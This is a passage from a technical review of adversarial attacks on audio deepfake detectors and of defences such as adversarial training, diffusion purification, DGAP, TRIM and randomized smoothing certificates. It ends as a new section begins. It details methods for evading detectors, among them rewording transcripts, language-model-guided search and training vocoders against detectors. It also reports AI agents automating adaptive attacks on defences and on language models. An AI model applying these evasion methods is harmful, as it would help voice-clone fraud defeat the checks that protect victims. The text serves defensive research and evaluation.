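A speech generator produces a new waveform whenever its text changes, and some waveforms are easier to detect than others. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What You Read Isn't What You Hear*, used this to attack detectors without touching the audio. If *G* is the generator, *T* the original transcript and *b* the bona fide score, the attacker looks for a transcript *T*′ that raises

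*b*(*G*(*T*′)) while keeping sim(*T*, *T*′) ≥ τ,

where sim is an automatic measure of how similar two sentences are in meaning, and τ is the lowest similarity allowed. The attack first leaves out each word in turn, generates the shortened sentence and notes the detector's score. It then works through the words, starting with those whose removal raised the score most, and tries replacements from a thesaurus or a language model. It keeps a replacement if the score rises and the new word has the same part of speech.

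The table shows the results against two commercial detectors, with 100 sentences for each generator.

| Generator | Fakes caught by detector A | Success against A (%) | Success against B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95% → 32% | 66.3 | 4.0 |
| F5 | 99% → 70% | 29.3 | 0 |
| Kokoro | 100% → 74% | 26.0 | 0 |
| Coqui | 100% → 98% | 2.0 | 0 |

Detector B resisted the attack largely by calling most recordings fake. On a separate benchmark, it passed only 28.1% of genuine speech, while Detector A passed 63.0%. Detector B is therefore not the better product, despite its resistance to the attack.

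Nguyen and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to training data. The fake sentences in ASVspoof 2019 are longer and more complex than the genuine ones, so a detector could learn to associate sentence structure with forgery. They also found that attacks succeeded less often against detectors that represented all the clips of one synthetic voice in nearly the same way, perhaps because such detectors respond to the voice rather than the words.

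However, much of the attack's success may come from repeated attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced one word at random, up to 5.7% of the fakes passed an open-source detector. At that rate, a few dozen random rewordings could often be enough, without any search for influential words. The attack queries the detector once for every word and more for every replacement it tries. Nguyen and colleagues do not compare the attack with the same number of random rewordings, or with generating the same sentence repeatedly, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the extra attempts.

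The rewording can also spoil the message. Nguyen and colleagues simulated a romance scam that used a clone of Brad Pitt's voice. Rewording one line raised its bona fide probability from 0.2% to 69.7%, but changed a request for help "immediately" into one for help "succinctly". In another line, kidney cancer became liver cancer. These changes passed automatic checks of meaning, but no listeners judged whether they would make a victim suspicious.

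### Letting a language model choose the input

Dehdashtian, Seidman and colleagues (2026), in *FoeGlass*, go further and let a language model write the whole text. Some of them work at Reality Defender, which sells a detector, and they present the method as a way for developers to find weaknesses. It repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes up to five sentences and, where the generator allows it, chooses settings such as speed and voice.
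2. The generator turns them into speech.
3. The detector returns the probability that the clip is genuine.
4. The program compares the clip with all the earlier ones and reports both results to the language model.

The comparison prevents the language model from repeating a successful sentence. Let *w*(*x*) be the representation of clip *x* in the speech model WavLM. The diversity of a new clip *x*′ is

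*d*(*x*′) = 1 − maxᵢ cos(*w*(*x*′), *w*(*x*ᵢ)),

where cos is the cosine similarity and *x*ᵢ are the earlier clips. If *d* is below 0.01, the program tells the language model to write something different. Using the average similarity instead of the maximum would let an exact repeat through as long as most of the other clips were different. The language model also receives up to 40 earlier attempts with their scores and the reasoning behind them, half of them recent failures and half the highest-scoring clips.

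Dehdashtian and colleagues generated 500 clips for each pairing of a detector and a generator, and repeated each experiment five times. As a baseline, the same language model wrote sentences without feedback. *FoeGlass* raised one detector's false-negative rate on the generator Kokoro from 0% to 39.72% when the language model had three examples from an earlier run, and to 7.52% without them. It raised another detector's rate on the generator VITS from 16.85% to 74.20% without examples, even though that detector had trained on speech from VITS.

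The gains from the search were uneven. One detector missed about 4% of the clips from the generator XTTS with or without the search. Four of the eight main detectors already missed more than 95% of Kokoro's speech in the baseline. The results on two larger detectors are more informative. The search raised their false-negative rates on Kokoro from 0% to 18.4% and from 0.6% to 27.2%.

These rates overstate the danger from a fraudster with a particular message. The language model could write about anything, and the published examples that passed are mostly small talk about dinner, films and weekend plans. An attacker who needs to ask for a bank transfer has far fewer sentences to choose from, and Dehdashtian and colleagues did not test that case.

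Retraining on the clips from *FoeGlass* cut RawNetLite's error rate on ordinary VITS speech from 49.6% to 8.2%, compared with 29.6% after training on clips from the baseline. AASIST's error rate fell from 15.2% to 0.2%, even though the search had used only RawNetLite. But Dehdashtian and colleagues did not run the search again on the retrained detectors, so the experiment does not show whether those detectors resist a new attack. The paper also does not report how many genuine recordings the retrained detectors flag as synthetic.

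### Training the generator against detectors

An attacker who can retrain the generator does not need to search for each new sentence. Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, kept the acoustic model *A* of a text-to-speech system unchanged and retrained its vocoder *V* to minimise

*L*_total = *L*_V + λ*L*_D, with *L*_D = Σₖ αₖ E[−log(1 − *D*ₖ(*V*(*A*(*t*))))].

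Here *t* is a text, *D*ₖ is detector *k*'s estimated probability that the speech is synthetic, and E is the average over texts. The first term, *L*_V, is the vocoder's usual training loss and protects the sound quality. The second term falls as the detectors' probabilities fall. The weights αₖ balance the detectors, and λ was 0.05. The detectors stay fixed, and their gradients change only the vocoder's parameters. The vocoder runs as fast after training as before, so an attacker could use it in a live call.

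The table gives the EER of three detectors, in per cent. The last column gives the Fréchet Audio Distance, which measures how far the statistics of the synthetic speech are from those of real speech.

| Vocoder | RawNet2 | TSSD | AASIST | Distance to real speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8 | 3.40 | 0.85 | 31.25 |
| Trained against RawNet2 | 39.05 | 38.33 | 21.09 | 22.95 |
| Trained against RawNet2 and TSSD | 43.87 | 43.31 | 23.26 | 17.81 |

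The training did not use AASIST, but AASIST's EER rose from 0.85% to 23.26%. At a threshold where RawNet2 accepted 94.6% of genuine clips, it detected only 7.3% of the fakes from the last vocoder.

Cui and colleagues suggest that the training removed flaws that people can hear and detectors use. The falling distance to real speech supports this, as does the finding that 20 expert listeners judged the retrained vocoders more realistic than the original. The transfer to AASIST would also fit if the vocoder had lost traces that several detectors use.

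Another possible explanation is that the changed vocoder was simply unfamiliar to the detectors. All three had trained on fakes from this one system with its original vocoder, so they may have learned little beyond that vocoder's traces, and detectors often fail on unfamiliar generators. Cui and colleagues did not test a vocoder given the same extra training without the detectors' loss, which would show how much of the effect came from training against the detectors. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) fine-tuned a vocoder to attack speaker verification, and this also made the speech harder to detect, which makes the explanation more plausible. The extra training might also account for some of the improvement in sound.

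Training a detector on the new speech would help to decide between the explanations, because the detector should recover if the traces have only changed but still fail if they have gone. Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026) did this for a different system in *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*. They retrained the acoustic model of the generator F5-TTS and left its vocoder unchanged. They used no existing detector to retrain it. The training signal came from a new network that learned to tell the generator's output from real speech passed through the same vocoder.

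The EER of a self-supervised detector on the generator's speech rose from 15.46% to 19.42%. Shin and colleagues then trained this detector on about 2,580 genuine recordings, each paired with a fake from the altered generator. The EER fell to 1.71% when the recordings came from the same collection as the test but from other speakers, and to 7.46% when they came from a different collection. In both cases, the detector also became better at catching fakes from the unaltered generator, which it had not trained on. The traces had therefore changed but not disappeared. Matching the loudness of the altered generator alone accounted for about half of the original rise in EER.

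The training that helped the detector recover also raised its EER on In-the-Wild, from 7.46% to 10.66% with the first collection and to 9.53% with the second. The change to the generator was milder than that of Cui and colleagues, which raised the EER of RawNet2 by 38 percentage points, so a detector might not recover as well from theirs.

Retraining only the vocoder may also leave some evidence of synthesis in the audio. When Shin and colleagues passed real speech through one vocoder, the detector could hardly distinguish it from the original recording (the EER was 38%). Most of the evidence appeared only when the acoustic model generated the spectrogram. With another vocoder the EER was 12%, so how much of the evidence each stage contributes depends on the system.

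An attacker who obtains the updated detector can train the generator against it again. Neither study repeats this cycle, so they do not show whether detectors would keep finding new traces or eventually find none. The answer depends on how closely synthetic speech can match real speech, which also limits how well any detector can do.

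## Defences and how they are tested

Retraining a detector on clips that fooled it helps mainly against similar clips. To stop perturbations they have not seen, developers also train the detector against a simulated attacker, clean each clip before scoring it, or look for signs of tampering. They usually report large gains, but an attacker who knows about a defence can adapt to it, and many published defences failed once someone did.

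### Why the attacker in the test must know the defence

Suppose a service rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of 1/128, or about 0.008, before the detector scores the clip. Most tiny changes to a sample then have no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. This makes the detector look more robust than it is. If the attacker moves a sample by 0.002, there is about a one-in-four chance that it rounds to the next multiple, which moves it by the full 0.008. The average change after rounding is therefore still about 0.002, and in the linear example from the section on gradient methods, the attacker would still move the score by about 1.28.

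Researchers call this gradient masking. The defence hides the gradient but does not remove the perturbations that fool the detector. The attacker can get round it by applying the rounding when computing the score and ignoring it when computing the gradient. If the defence includes random steps, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, as in attacks designed to survive playback.

In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan protected the detector AASIST by rounding the audio samples. Its EER was 4.1% against perturbations computed without regard to the rounding, but rose to 16.7% when the attacker took the rounding into account with the same perturbation budget.

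Image research has many examples of defences that failed against adaptive attacks. Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting attacked inputs, and each failed once they optimised the attack against the statistic that the method measured. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) later examined nine defences accepted at a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients (both studies are cited in *TriShieldRAG*, 2026). In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each needs careful tuning to its defence. According to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, progress has been slow even on small perturbations, and lax evaluations have often held it back.

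Some checks can expose a weak test. With an unlimited budget, an attacker could replace the fake with a genuine recording, so an attack that still fails at very large budgets is not working properly. If the success rate keeps rising with more steps, the attacker stopped too early. AutoAttack, the fixed collection of attacks that *MixedTruth* used, provides a common minimum test, but none of its attacks is designed for a particular defence. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public robustness benchmark.

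### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the detector during training and teaches it to classify the attacked clips correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(θ; *x* + δ, *y*) ],

where θ stands for the detector's parameters, *y* is the correct label, *L* is the training loss and E is the average over the training clips. For each clip, a few steps of projected gradient descent look for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The developer then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed clip. The detector has no extra component for an attacker to work around, so an ordinary gradient attack on the finished detector is already an attack on the defence.

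Kawa, Plata and Syga applied adversarial training to speech in 2022 by training detectors on perturbed fakes. Kayhan and Yan point out that such training often protects only against the kinds of attack it included.

In *I Can Hear You*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that perturbing the waveform during training made a detector worse. They proposed frequency-selective adversarial training (F-SAT), which perturbs only the high frequencies, because RawNet3, their starting point, kept most of its accuracy when they removed the low frequencies. Accuracy fell markedly only when the filter's cutoff reached about 4 kHz for genuine speech and 6 kHz for fakes, so the network was relying on frequencies that contribute little to what listeners hear. An attacker can change these frequencies with little effect on how the speech sounds. But a developer cannot discard the high frequencies, because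 the low frequencies alone do not contain enough evidence for an effective detector.

F-SAT splits each clip into the strength and the phase of its frequencies and leaves the phase alone. It takes two gradient steps on the strengths between 4 and 8 kHz, in the direction that raises the loss, and rebuilds the waveform. The detector trains on both versions of the clip, with the loss

*L*_total = *L*_clean + 0.1 · *L*_robust.

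The table shows the percentage of fakes caught, then the percentage of genuine clips passed. The attacker also altered the genuine clips to make them look fake. "Random effects" means that most training clips received a randomly chosen audio effect.

| Training of RawNet3 | No attack | Attack on the waveform | Attack on the spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 / 96.1 | 3.5 / 97.9 | 8.3 / 80.4 |
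| Random effects | 94.7 / 97.6 | 66.1 / 74.7 | 57.3 / 63.0 |
| Random effects and waveform perturbations | 82.5 / 94.7 | 12.4 / 87.1 | 15.2 / 66.5 |
| Random effects and F-SAT | 96.4 / 97.5 | 88.0 / 90.2 | 91.5 / 93.3 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the gain over ordinary RawNet3 as 7.7 percentage points on clean speech and 29.3 points on corrupted and attacked speech. The table implies a larger gain on clean speech, about 11 points when averaged over fakes and genuine clips. About ten of those points come from the random effects and less than one from F-SAT, which contributes much more against attacks.

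The attacks in the table were weak, however, because they took only two steps. On the waveform, each step changed a sample by at most 0.00004, so an attack that starts from the original clip can change a sample by at most 0.00008, less than its budget of 0.0001. That budget is a twentieth of the one in the attack on TruMix, and the resulting noise was 58 decibels quieter than the speech. When Zhang and colleagues allowed five steps, the detector caught 80.9% of the fakes instead of 88.0%, and the share of genuine clips it passed fell from 90.2% to 66.7%. Against a five-step attack on the whole spectrum, it caught 69.4% of fakes and passed 63.8% of genuine clips. It did well only when the attacker kept to the 4–8 kHz band used in training, where it caught 93.4% of fakes. They report no attack with more than five steps.

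F-SAT may also offer little protection on the telephone, because ordinary telephone lines remove the evidence above 4 kHz that it protects. Zhang and colleagues did not test telephone recordings, but the most damaging of the 24 kinds of corruption they tested reduced the sampling rate and then restored it, which also removes high frequencies. Training with F-SAT takes eight days on one graphics processor, compared with two days for ordinary training. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also confines the training perturbations to chosen frequency bands, spaced roughly like those of human hearing.

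Adversarial training works even worse for detectors of AI-generated images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, tried three versions of it on four detectors and two collections of images. In 19 of the 24 cases, the trained detector classified at most 62% of unattacked images correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Two detectors still classified over 95% of unattacked images correctly, but almost none when attacked with projected gradient descent.

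A network trained in the same way to tell dogs from cats did not collapse. As the image detectors learned to ignore perturbations, their internal features kept less information about whether an image was real, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to this trade-off. A likely reason is that a dog's shape is far larger than any perturbation within the budget, while a generator's traces may be no larger than the perturbation. A detector that learns to ignore every change of that size must then ignore the traces too. The speech results fit this explanation, because F-SAT leaves most of the spectrum unperturbed, so the detector has to ignore much less.

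### Cleaning the clip first

Purification leaves the detector unchanged and processes each clip before scoring it. The most common method uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise step by step and can therefore turn noise into speech or images. The defender mixes the clip with random noise,

*x*ₜ = √ᾱₜ · *x* + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · noise,

and then has the network remove the noise. The number ᾱₜ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the noise level *t* rises. If it is 0.64, the clip has a weight of 0.8 and the noise a weight of 0.6. A perturbation that changes the clip by 0.01 then changes the mixture by only 0.008, and the noise hides it. The network rebuilds the fine detail from what it learned in training, so most of the perturbation disappears.

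AudioPure applied diffusion-based purification to recordings of single spoken commands in 2023, and WavePurifier extended it to longer speech. Both were designed to help a speech recogniser recover the right words, which survive a good deal of rebuilding. Purifying a fake before it reaches a detector may instead make it look genuine, because the process can remove a vocoder's traces, which are as faint as a perturbation. If the diffusion model was trained only on human speech, it will also tend to replace what it removes with human-sounding detail.

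Kayhan and Yan found that stronger purification made the detector AASIST less accurate, even though they had trained their diffusion model on both genuine and fake speech. When they purified every clip moderately, AASIST had an EER of 1.9% on unattacked clips and 20.8% on clips attacked with projected gradient descent. Stronger purification should remove more of the perturbation, but it raised the two rates to 6.3% and 24.4%.

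Their own method, detection-guided adaptive purification (DGAP), cleans strongly only when it finds signs of an attack. It first purifies the clip lightly and measures how far the bona fide score falls:

*d*(*x*) = *b*(*x*) − *b*(*P*_light(*x*)).

An attacked fake scores as genuine only because of its perturbation, so even light purification should lower its score sharply, while the score of an ordinary clip should hardly change. DGAP measures this change, *d*, and compares it with the threshold μ + γσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of *d* on unattacked clips. If *d* exceeds the threshold, DGAP purifies the original clip strongly and scores the result. Otherwise it scores the clip as it is. A smaller γ makes DGAP purify more clips strongly.

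Kayhan and Yan tested DGAP on three raw-waveform detectors and compared it with nine other defences, including filters, rounding, added noise, two kinds of diffusion purification, and randomised smoothing, which averages the score over noisy copies. The table shows the two strongest types of rival defence. Each cell gives the EER in per cent without an attack, then the average EER over three attacks computed without knowledge of the defence.

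| Detector | No defence | Rounding | Purifying every clip | DGAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.2 → 52.6 | 4.1 → 5.5 | 4.1 → 8.4 | 1.8 → 3.8 |
| RawGAT-ST | 1.3 → 22.7 | 2.2 → 14.6 | 3.2 → 8.1 | 1.7 → 3.5 |
| Res-TSSDNet | 2.2 → 48.7 | 8.3 → 28.1 | 4.5 → 25.2 | 2.8 → 18.8 |

DGAP had the lowest average EER on every detector and reduced performance only slightly on unattacked speech. But when the attacker knew the defence, its EER under attack rose to 25.0% with AASIST and 13.3% with RawGAT-ST. The attacker optimised the final score of the whole process, including the decision whether to purify. The resulting perturbations kept *d* just below the threshold, and DGAP flagged only about a third of the attacked fakes, compared with more than 90% before.

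The ranking of defences also changed when the attacker knew the defence. With the AASIST detector, simple rounding had an equal error rate (EER) of 16.7% under attack, lower than DGAP's, but it raised the EER on unattacked clips to 3.3%, while DGAP's stayed at zero. With RawGAT-ST, DGAP had an EER of 13.3% under attack, compared with 14.2% for a band-pass filter. That is a difference of one fake clip, since the test used 120 fake and 120 genuine clips for each detector.

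A determined attacker would probably do better than this test suggests. Kayhan and Yan used 20 gradient steps and averaged eight random runs at each step, whereas their simpler attack on RawGAT-ST needed 100 steps. When computing the gradient, they also treated the purifier as if it left its input unchanged, because following the gradient through it takes a lot of computation. They warn that more steps or more runs could weaken the defence further. They did not run this test on Res-TSSDNet, which DGAP protected least.

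Computing time limits researchers more than fraudsters. With AASIST, light purification takes about 6 seconds per clip and strong purification another 42. An attack with 20 steps and eight runs per step runs purification 160 times, taking between 16 minutes and just over two hours per clip if the runs follow one another. A longer attack is hard to run on the thousands of clips a researcher needs, but feasible for a fraudster who needs one convincing sentence. DGAP also slows the defender. A bank would need 8 to 15 seconds to process each ordinary clip. Attacked clips that trigger strong purification take much longer, and if the service returns its answer as soon as it is ready, the attacker can infer from the delay that the clip looked suspicious.

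### Combining detectors and catching tampered clips

A service can run several detectors and flag a clip if any of them does, so an attacker must evade all of them at once. But three detectors that each flag 1% of genuine clips can together flag up to 3%, which matters a great deal when fakes are rare. An attacker who has copies of the detectors can also optimise against all of them together, as Eddoubi and colleagues did with seven image detectors. Combining detectors should help most when they use different kinds of evidence, as when TruMix judges speech and background separately.

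Another option is to look for attacked clips and refuse to score them. DGAP does this in its first step, and Wang and colleagues trained a one-class method on genuine speech to catch playback attacks. An adaptive attacker then tries to pass this check as well as fool the detector, which is how Carlini and Wagner defeated the ten detection methods.

TRIM, the defence that Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed for image detectors after adversarial training failed, does not refuse suspicious inputs but reverses their verdicts. Its first check uses the entropy of the detector's output,

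*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ are the probabilities of "real" and "fake". *H* is near zero when the detector is almost certain and highest at 50–50. Attacks that follow the gradient tend to produce extreme certainty, and attacks that rely on queries tend to stop near the boundary. If *H* lies outside the range normal for unattacked images, TRIM assumes an attack and swaps the verdict. If the image passes, a second check blurs it slightly, crops it at random and sometimes flips it. TRIM also swaps the verdict if the detector's output changes too much.

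Under six ordinary attacks, undefended detectors classified between 3% and 16% of images correctly on average. With TRIM, the average over four detectors was 92.0% on one dataset and 84.0% on the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then designed two attacks to evade the entropy check, projected gradient descent with an eighth of the usual budget and a Carlini–Wagner attack that aimed only to reach the decision boundary. Against these attacks, average accuracy was between 14% and 37% with the entropy check alone, depending on the detector and dataset, and between 58% and 91% with both checks.

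These attacks were gentler versions of standard ones, and neither took the second check into account. A fuller test would include the random blurring and cropping in the optimisation, much as Mamede and colleagues did when they optimised over randomly altered copies. It would also try to exploit the swapping rule by making a fake image look even more fake than usual, until the detector's certainty fell outside the normal range and TRIM changed the verdict to "real". DGAP does not have this weakness, because it sends a suspicious clip back to the detector after cleaning it.

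### Detectors that explain their verdicts

Audio language models take a recording and a question as input and answer in words, so a developer can ask them for reasons as well as a verdict. These reasons might still reveal that something is wrong when an attack changes the verdict. Nguyen, Fleming and Le (2026) tested this in *SARA* with five open models. They trained the models on ASVspoof 2019 to comment on six aspects of a clip, such as its rhythm, hesitations, breathing and background noise, and then give a verdict. The table compares these models with versions trained to give only a verdict. All figures are percentages.

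| Model | Accuracy without attack | Success of sound effects | Success of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 92.1 → 97.0 | 25.6 → 46.3 | 95.6 → 90.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 98.0 → 98.2 | 36.6 → 45.7 | 82.8 → 31.5 |
| Granite | 99.9 → 96.1 | 34.4 → 49.7 | 94.3 → 51.8 |
| Phi-4 | 97.8 → 96.4 | 40.7 → 46.1 | 31.1 → 52.6 |
| Gemma 3n | 99.9 → 95.6 | 30.6 → 49.1 | 54.9 → 82.8 |

Reasoning improved Audio Flamingo's accuracy but reduced that of Granite, Phi-4 and Gemma. It made every model easier to fool with noise, changes of pitch and speed, and similar effects. It had mixed results against the rewording attack described in the previous section. Where it helped, part of the improvement came from better recognition of unfamiliar fakes, since without reasoning Granite and Audio Flamingo classified only about 36% of these clips correctly even before the rewording.

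Even the best model answered only 49.4% of questions about the sound of a recording correctly, so many of the reasons the models gave had little connection with the audio. Their explanations may still give a forensic examiner something to check, but a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often the model's reasons supported its verdict. Sound effects lowered this rate by 14 percentage points on average and rewording by only 4, so a reworded fake often came with a consistent argument for the wrong answer. They also trained a separate classifier to spot attacked clips from the reasoning and the model's confidence, without the audio. Its F1 score was 77.6%, but fell to 53.7% on explanations from models trained with a different set of synthetic examples. Calling every clip attacked would give an F1 score of 67% if half the clips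 were attacked.

The SARA tests do not measure robustness to an attacker who knows the defence. The sound effects were not optimised against any model, and nobody tried to produce clips that would yield both a wrong verdict and convincing reasons. An attacker with full access to such a model could optimise a clip for both, because the model computes its verdict and its reasons from the same audio.

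### Automating the attacker

AI agents can now do some of the work of designing adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues' view that nobody can automate this work was reasonable in 2020, when a person had to read about each defence, guess its weak point and write an attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents descriptions and code for 75 defences of image classifiers and asked them to produce images that broke each one. Of these, 51 were implementations from published research and 24 were simplified versions written for teaching. In the first results, the best agent succeeded on 21% of the research defences. In the final version of the study, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported 37% for their best combination of agents, and 87% on the teaching versions.

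Models improved quickly, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet breaking 13% of the research defences to Claude Opus 4 breaking 30%, although their scores on the teaching versions were almost the same. Both models are now old, so 37% probably understates what current agents can do. An agent's success may also be weaker evidence against a defence than a careful human attack, because Carlini and colleagues had to simplify some defences or choose settings for them, and they warn against treating each success as conclusive about the original defence.

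*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents designed general algorithms for attacking language models, and that these outperformed more than 30 published algorithms. It proposes such automated attacks as the minimum test for any new defence.

Tramèr and colleagues' claim therefore no longer holds as stated. They were right that adaptive attacks need tuning to each defence, but an agent can now sometimes do this tuning. An agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence of robustness, because the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* failed on most research defences, including some that researchers had already broken by hand.

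The evaluations of F-SAT, DGAP and SARA did not use such agents. The closest equivalent for speech is the program that Müller and colleagues run against Resemble AI's detector. The program searches automatically but chooses from a fixed list of everyday effects. An agent with the published DGAP code could go further by varying the number of steps, the number of random runs and the way it computes the gradient. Kayhan and Yan suggest changes that would make the agent's task harder, including light purification at a randomly chosen strength. A developer who adopted them would need to repeat the attack on the new version.

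## What can be proved about a detector

When an attack on a detector fails, a better attack might still succeed. A proof can rule this out, but only for the attacks it covers. Researchers have proved three types of result about detectors, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Type of result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case certificate | No change to this recording within a stated budget alters the verdict | Changes outside the budget |
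| Average-case certificate | A change drawn at random from a stated distribution alters the verdict with at most a stated probability | Changes that an attacker picks |
| Detection limit | No detector of any kind can exceed a stated accuracy | Whether a real detector comes near the limit |

### Smoothing a detector with noise

Randomised smoothing gives worst-case certificates for networks of any size. The defender makes many copies of a recording, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the detector on all of them and returns the most common verdict. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how large a change this verdict is certain to withstand.

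Suppose that the noise on each sample follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a noisy copy of the recording *x* receives the winning verdict with probability *p*, which is more than one half. The majority verdict then stays the same for every change δ that satisfies

‖δ‖₂ < *R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean norm of δ. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because a normally distributed quantity is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time. The theorem holds for any detector, from a simple filter to a large self-supervised model.

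The proof looks for the detector that would suffer most. If an attacker shifts the recording by δ, the noisy copies spread around *x* + δ instead of *x*. Of all the detectors that give the winning verdict to a share *p* of the copies around *x*, the one that loses most votes after the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of votes falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

and every other detector keeps at least that many. With σ = 0.01 and *p* = 0.99, a shift with a norm of 0.01 leaves at least 91% of the votes, a shift of 0.02 leaves 63%, and a shift of 0.0233 leaves exactly half. For any larger shift, some detector with the same vote share changes its verdict. A proof that uses only σ and *p* therefore cannot certify a larger radius.

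A bank never sees the fake as it was before the attack, but it can still use the certificate. If the clip it receives has a certified radius of 0.023, the detector gives the same verdict to every recording within 0.023 of it, including the original fake if the attacker changed it by less than that. The certificate guarantees only that the verdict is stable, so a fake that the detector mistakes for genuine speech can also have a large certified radius.

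The bank can also use a threshold other than a simple majority. Cohen and colleagues mention a later result, that Φ⁻¹ of the vote share changes by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ. If the bank flags a call when at least a share τ of the copies look synthetic, a flagged fake with share *p* therefore stays flagged within a radius of σ[Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(τ)]. In the example, lowering τ from 50% to 10% extends the radius from 0.023 to 0.036, but the bank then flags more genuine calls.

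### How small the certified changes are

A certified radius of 0.023 is tiny for audio. Spread evenly over the 64,000 samples of a four-second clip, it allows a change of 0.00009 per sample, about three of the smallest steps in 16-bit audio. The attack on TruMix could change each sample by up to 0.002. A change of that size on every sample has a norm of 0.51, 22 times the certified radius.

To certify a change that large with the same vote share, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of 0.22. Speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.05 would then be about 13 decibels quieter than the noise. In general, to certify a change spread evenly across the clip, the noise must be √*d*/Φ⁻¹(*p*) times as strong as the change, where *d* is the number of samples. For a four-second clip and a 99% vote, the factor is 109, or 41 decibels.

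Some detectors can withstand such noise. The linear detector from the section on gradient methods, whose weights are all 0.01 or −0.01, adds up evidence from 64,000 samples, so most of the noise cancels. If a fake's score is 1.28 from the boundary, the detector would still classify 99% of its noisy copies correctly at σ = 0.22. Cohen and colleagues prove that for a linear detector the certificate gives the fake's true distance to the boundary, which is 0.51 here.

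Real detectors do much worse. In tests by Uddin and colleagues, much weaker noise reduced the accuracy of raw-waveform detectors to near chance. Developers can train a detector on noisy speech, but noise 13 decibels above the speech hides many of the words and probably all of the much fainter traces of a vocoder.

Another option is to remove the added noise before the detector scores each copy. *AudioPure*, the purification method for spoken commands, does this with a diffusion model, and *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) reports better certified accuracy than smoothing without the denoiser in nearly all its comparisons. Larger values of σ still certified larger changes but lowered accuracy on unattacked audio. The method suits spoken commands because denoising preserves the words, but it may remove the traces that reveal a fake, which is also why purification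 can make a fake look genuine.

### The cost of counting votes

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a lower confidence limit in the formula. The sample size therefore limits the certified radius. If 10,000 copies all receive the same verdict, and the defender accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, the lower limit on *p* is 99.93% and the certified radius is 3.2σ, however stable the detector is. Doubling that radius without adding more noise would take about 90 billion copies.

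Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, used 10,000 copies and this error rate to test a network that recognises single spoken words in one-second clips. The table gives the share of 5,074 clips that the smoothed network classified correctly with some certified radius, and the median radius.

| Noise σ | Correct and certified (%) | Median radius | Radius relative to the speech (dB) |
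|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 92.3 | 0.008 | −84 |
| 0.005 | 92.6 | 0.016 | −78 |
| 0.01 | 92.7 | 0.032 | −72 |
| 0.02 | 92.1 | 0.064 | −66 |

Every median radius is 3.2 times σ, the largest that can be proved with 10,000 copies. The vote was therefore unanimous for at least half the clips, and the number of copies limited their radius. Accuracy hardly fell as the noise grew, so the network could probably have tolerated more noise. Even at σ = 0.02, though, the certificate covers only changes at least 66 decibels quieter than the speech, while the perturbations against TruMix were louder, averaging 35 decibels below the recording. Noise also interferes less with recognising a word than with recognising a vocoder.

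### Limits per sample

The Euclidean radius does not itself shrink as a recording gets longer, but attackers' budgets usually limit the change to each sample. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, asked whether some other kind of noise could certify such budgets better. They proved that if the noise on each sample is independent, symmetric and continuous with standard deviation σ, the largest certifiable change per sample is at most

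σ/(2√2 · √*d*) · [1/√(1 − *p*₁) + 1/√*p*₂],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the vote shares of the two leading verdicts. For a 99% vote on 64,000 samples with σ = 0.01, this comes to 0.00028, compared with the 0.00009 that normal noise certifies. To reach the budget of 0.002, even the best noise of this kind would have to be 3 decibels louder than the speech.

Their proof uses a classifier that adds up all the samples. The sum of many independent noises is almost normally distributed whatever the shape of each noise's distribution, so changing that shape gains little. Some shapes do much worse. Uniform noise with the same standard deviation of 0.01, for example, certifies robustness only to changes of less than 0.0000006 per sample, a small fraction of one 16-bit step.

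Cohen and colleagues note that a larger image of the same scene tolerates more noise because neighbouring pixels carry overlapping information. A longer recording may likewise give a detector more evidence to average, as it does for the linear detector. This helps only if the traces of synthesis continue throughout the recording and the detector learns to combine them.

### Changes outside the certificate

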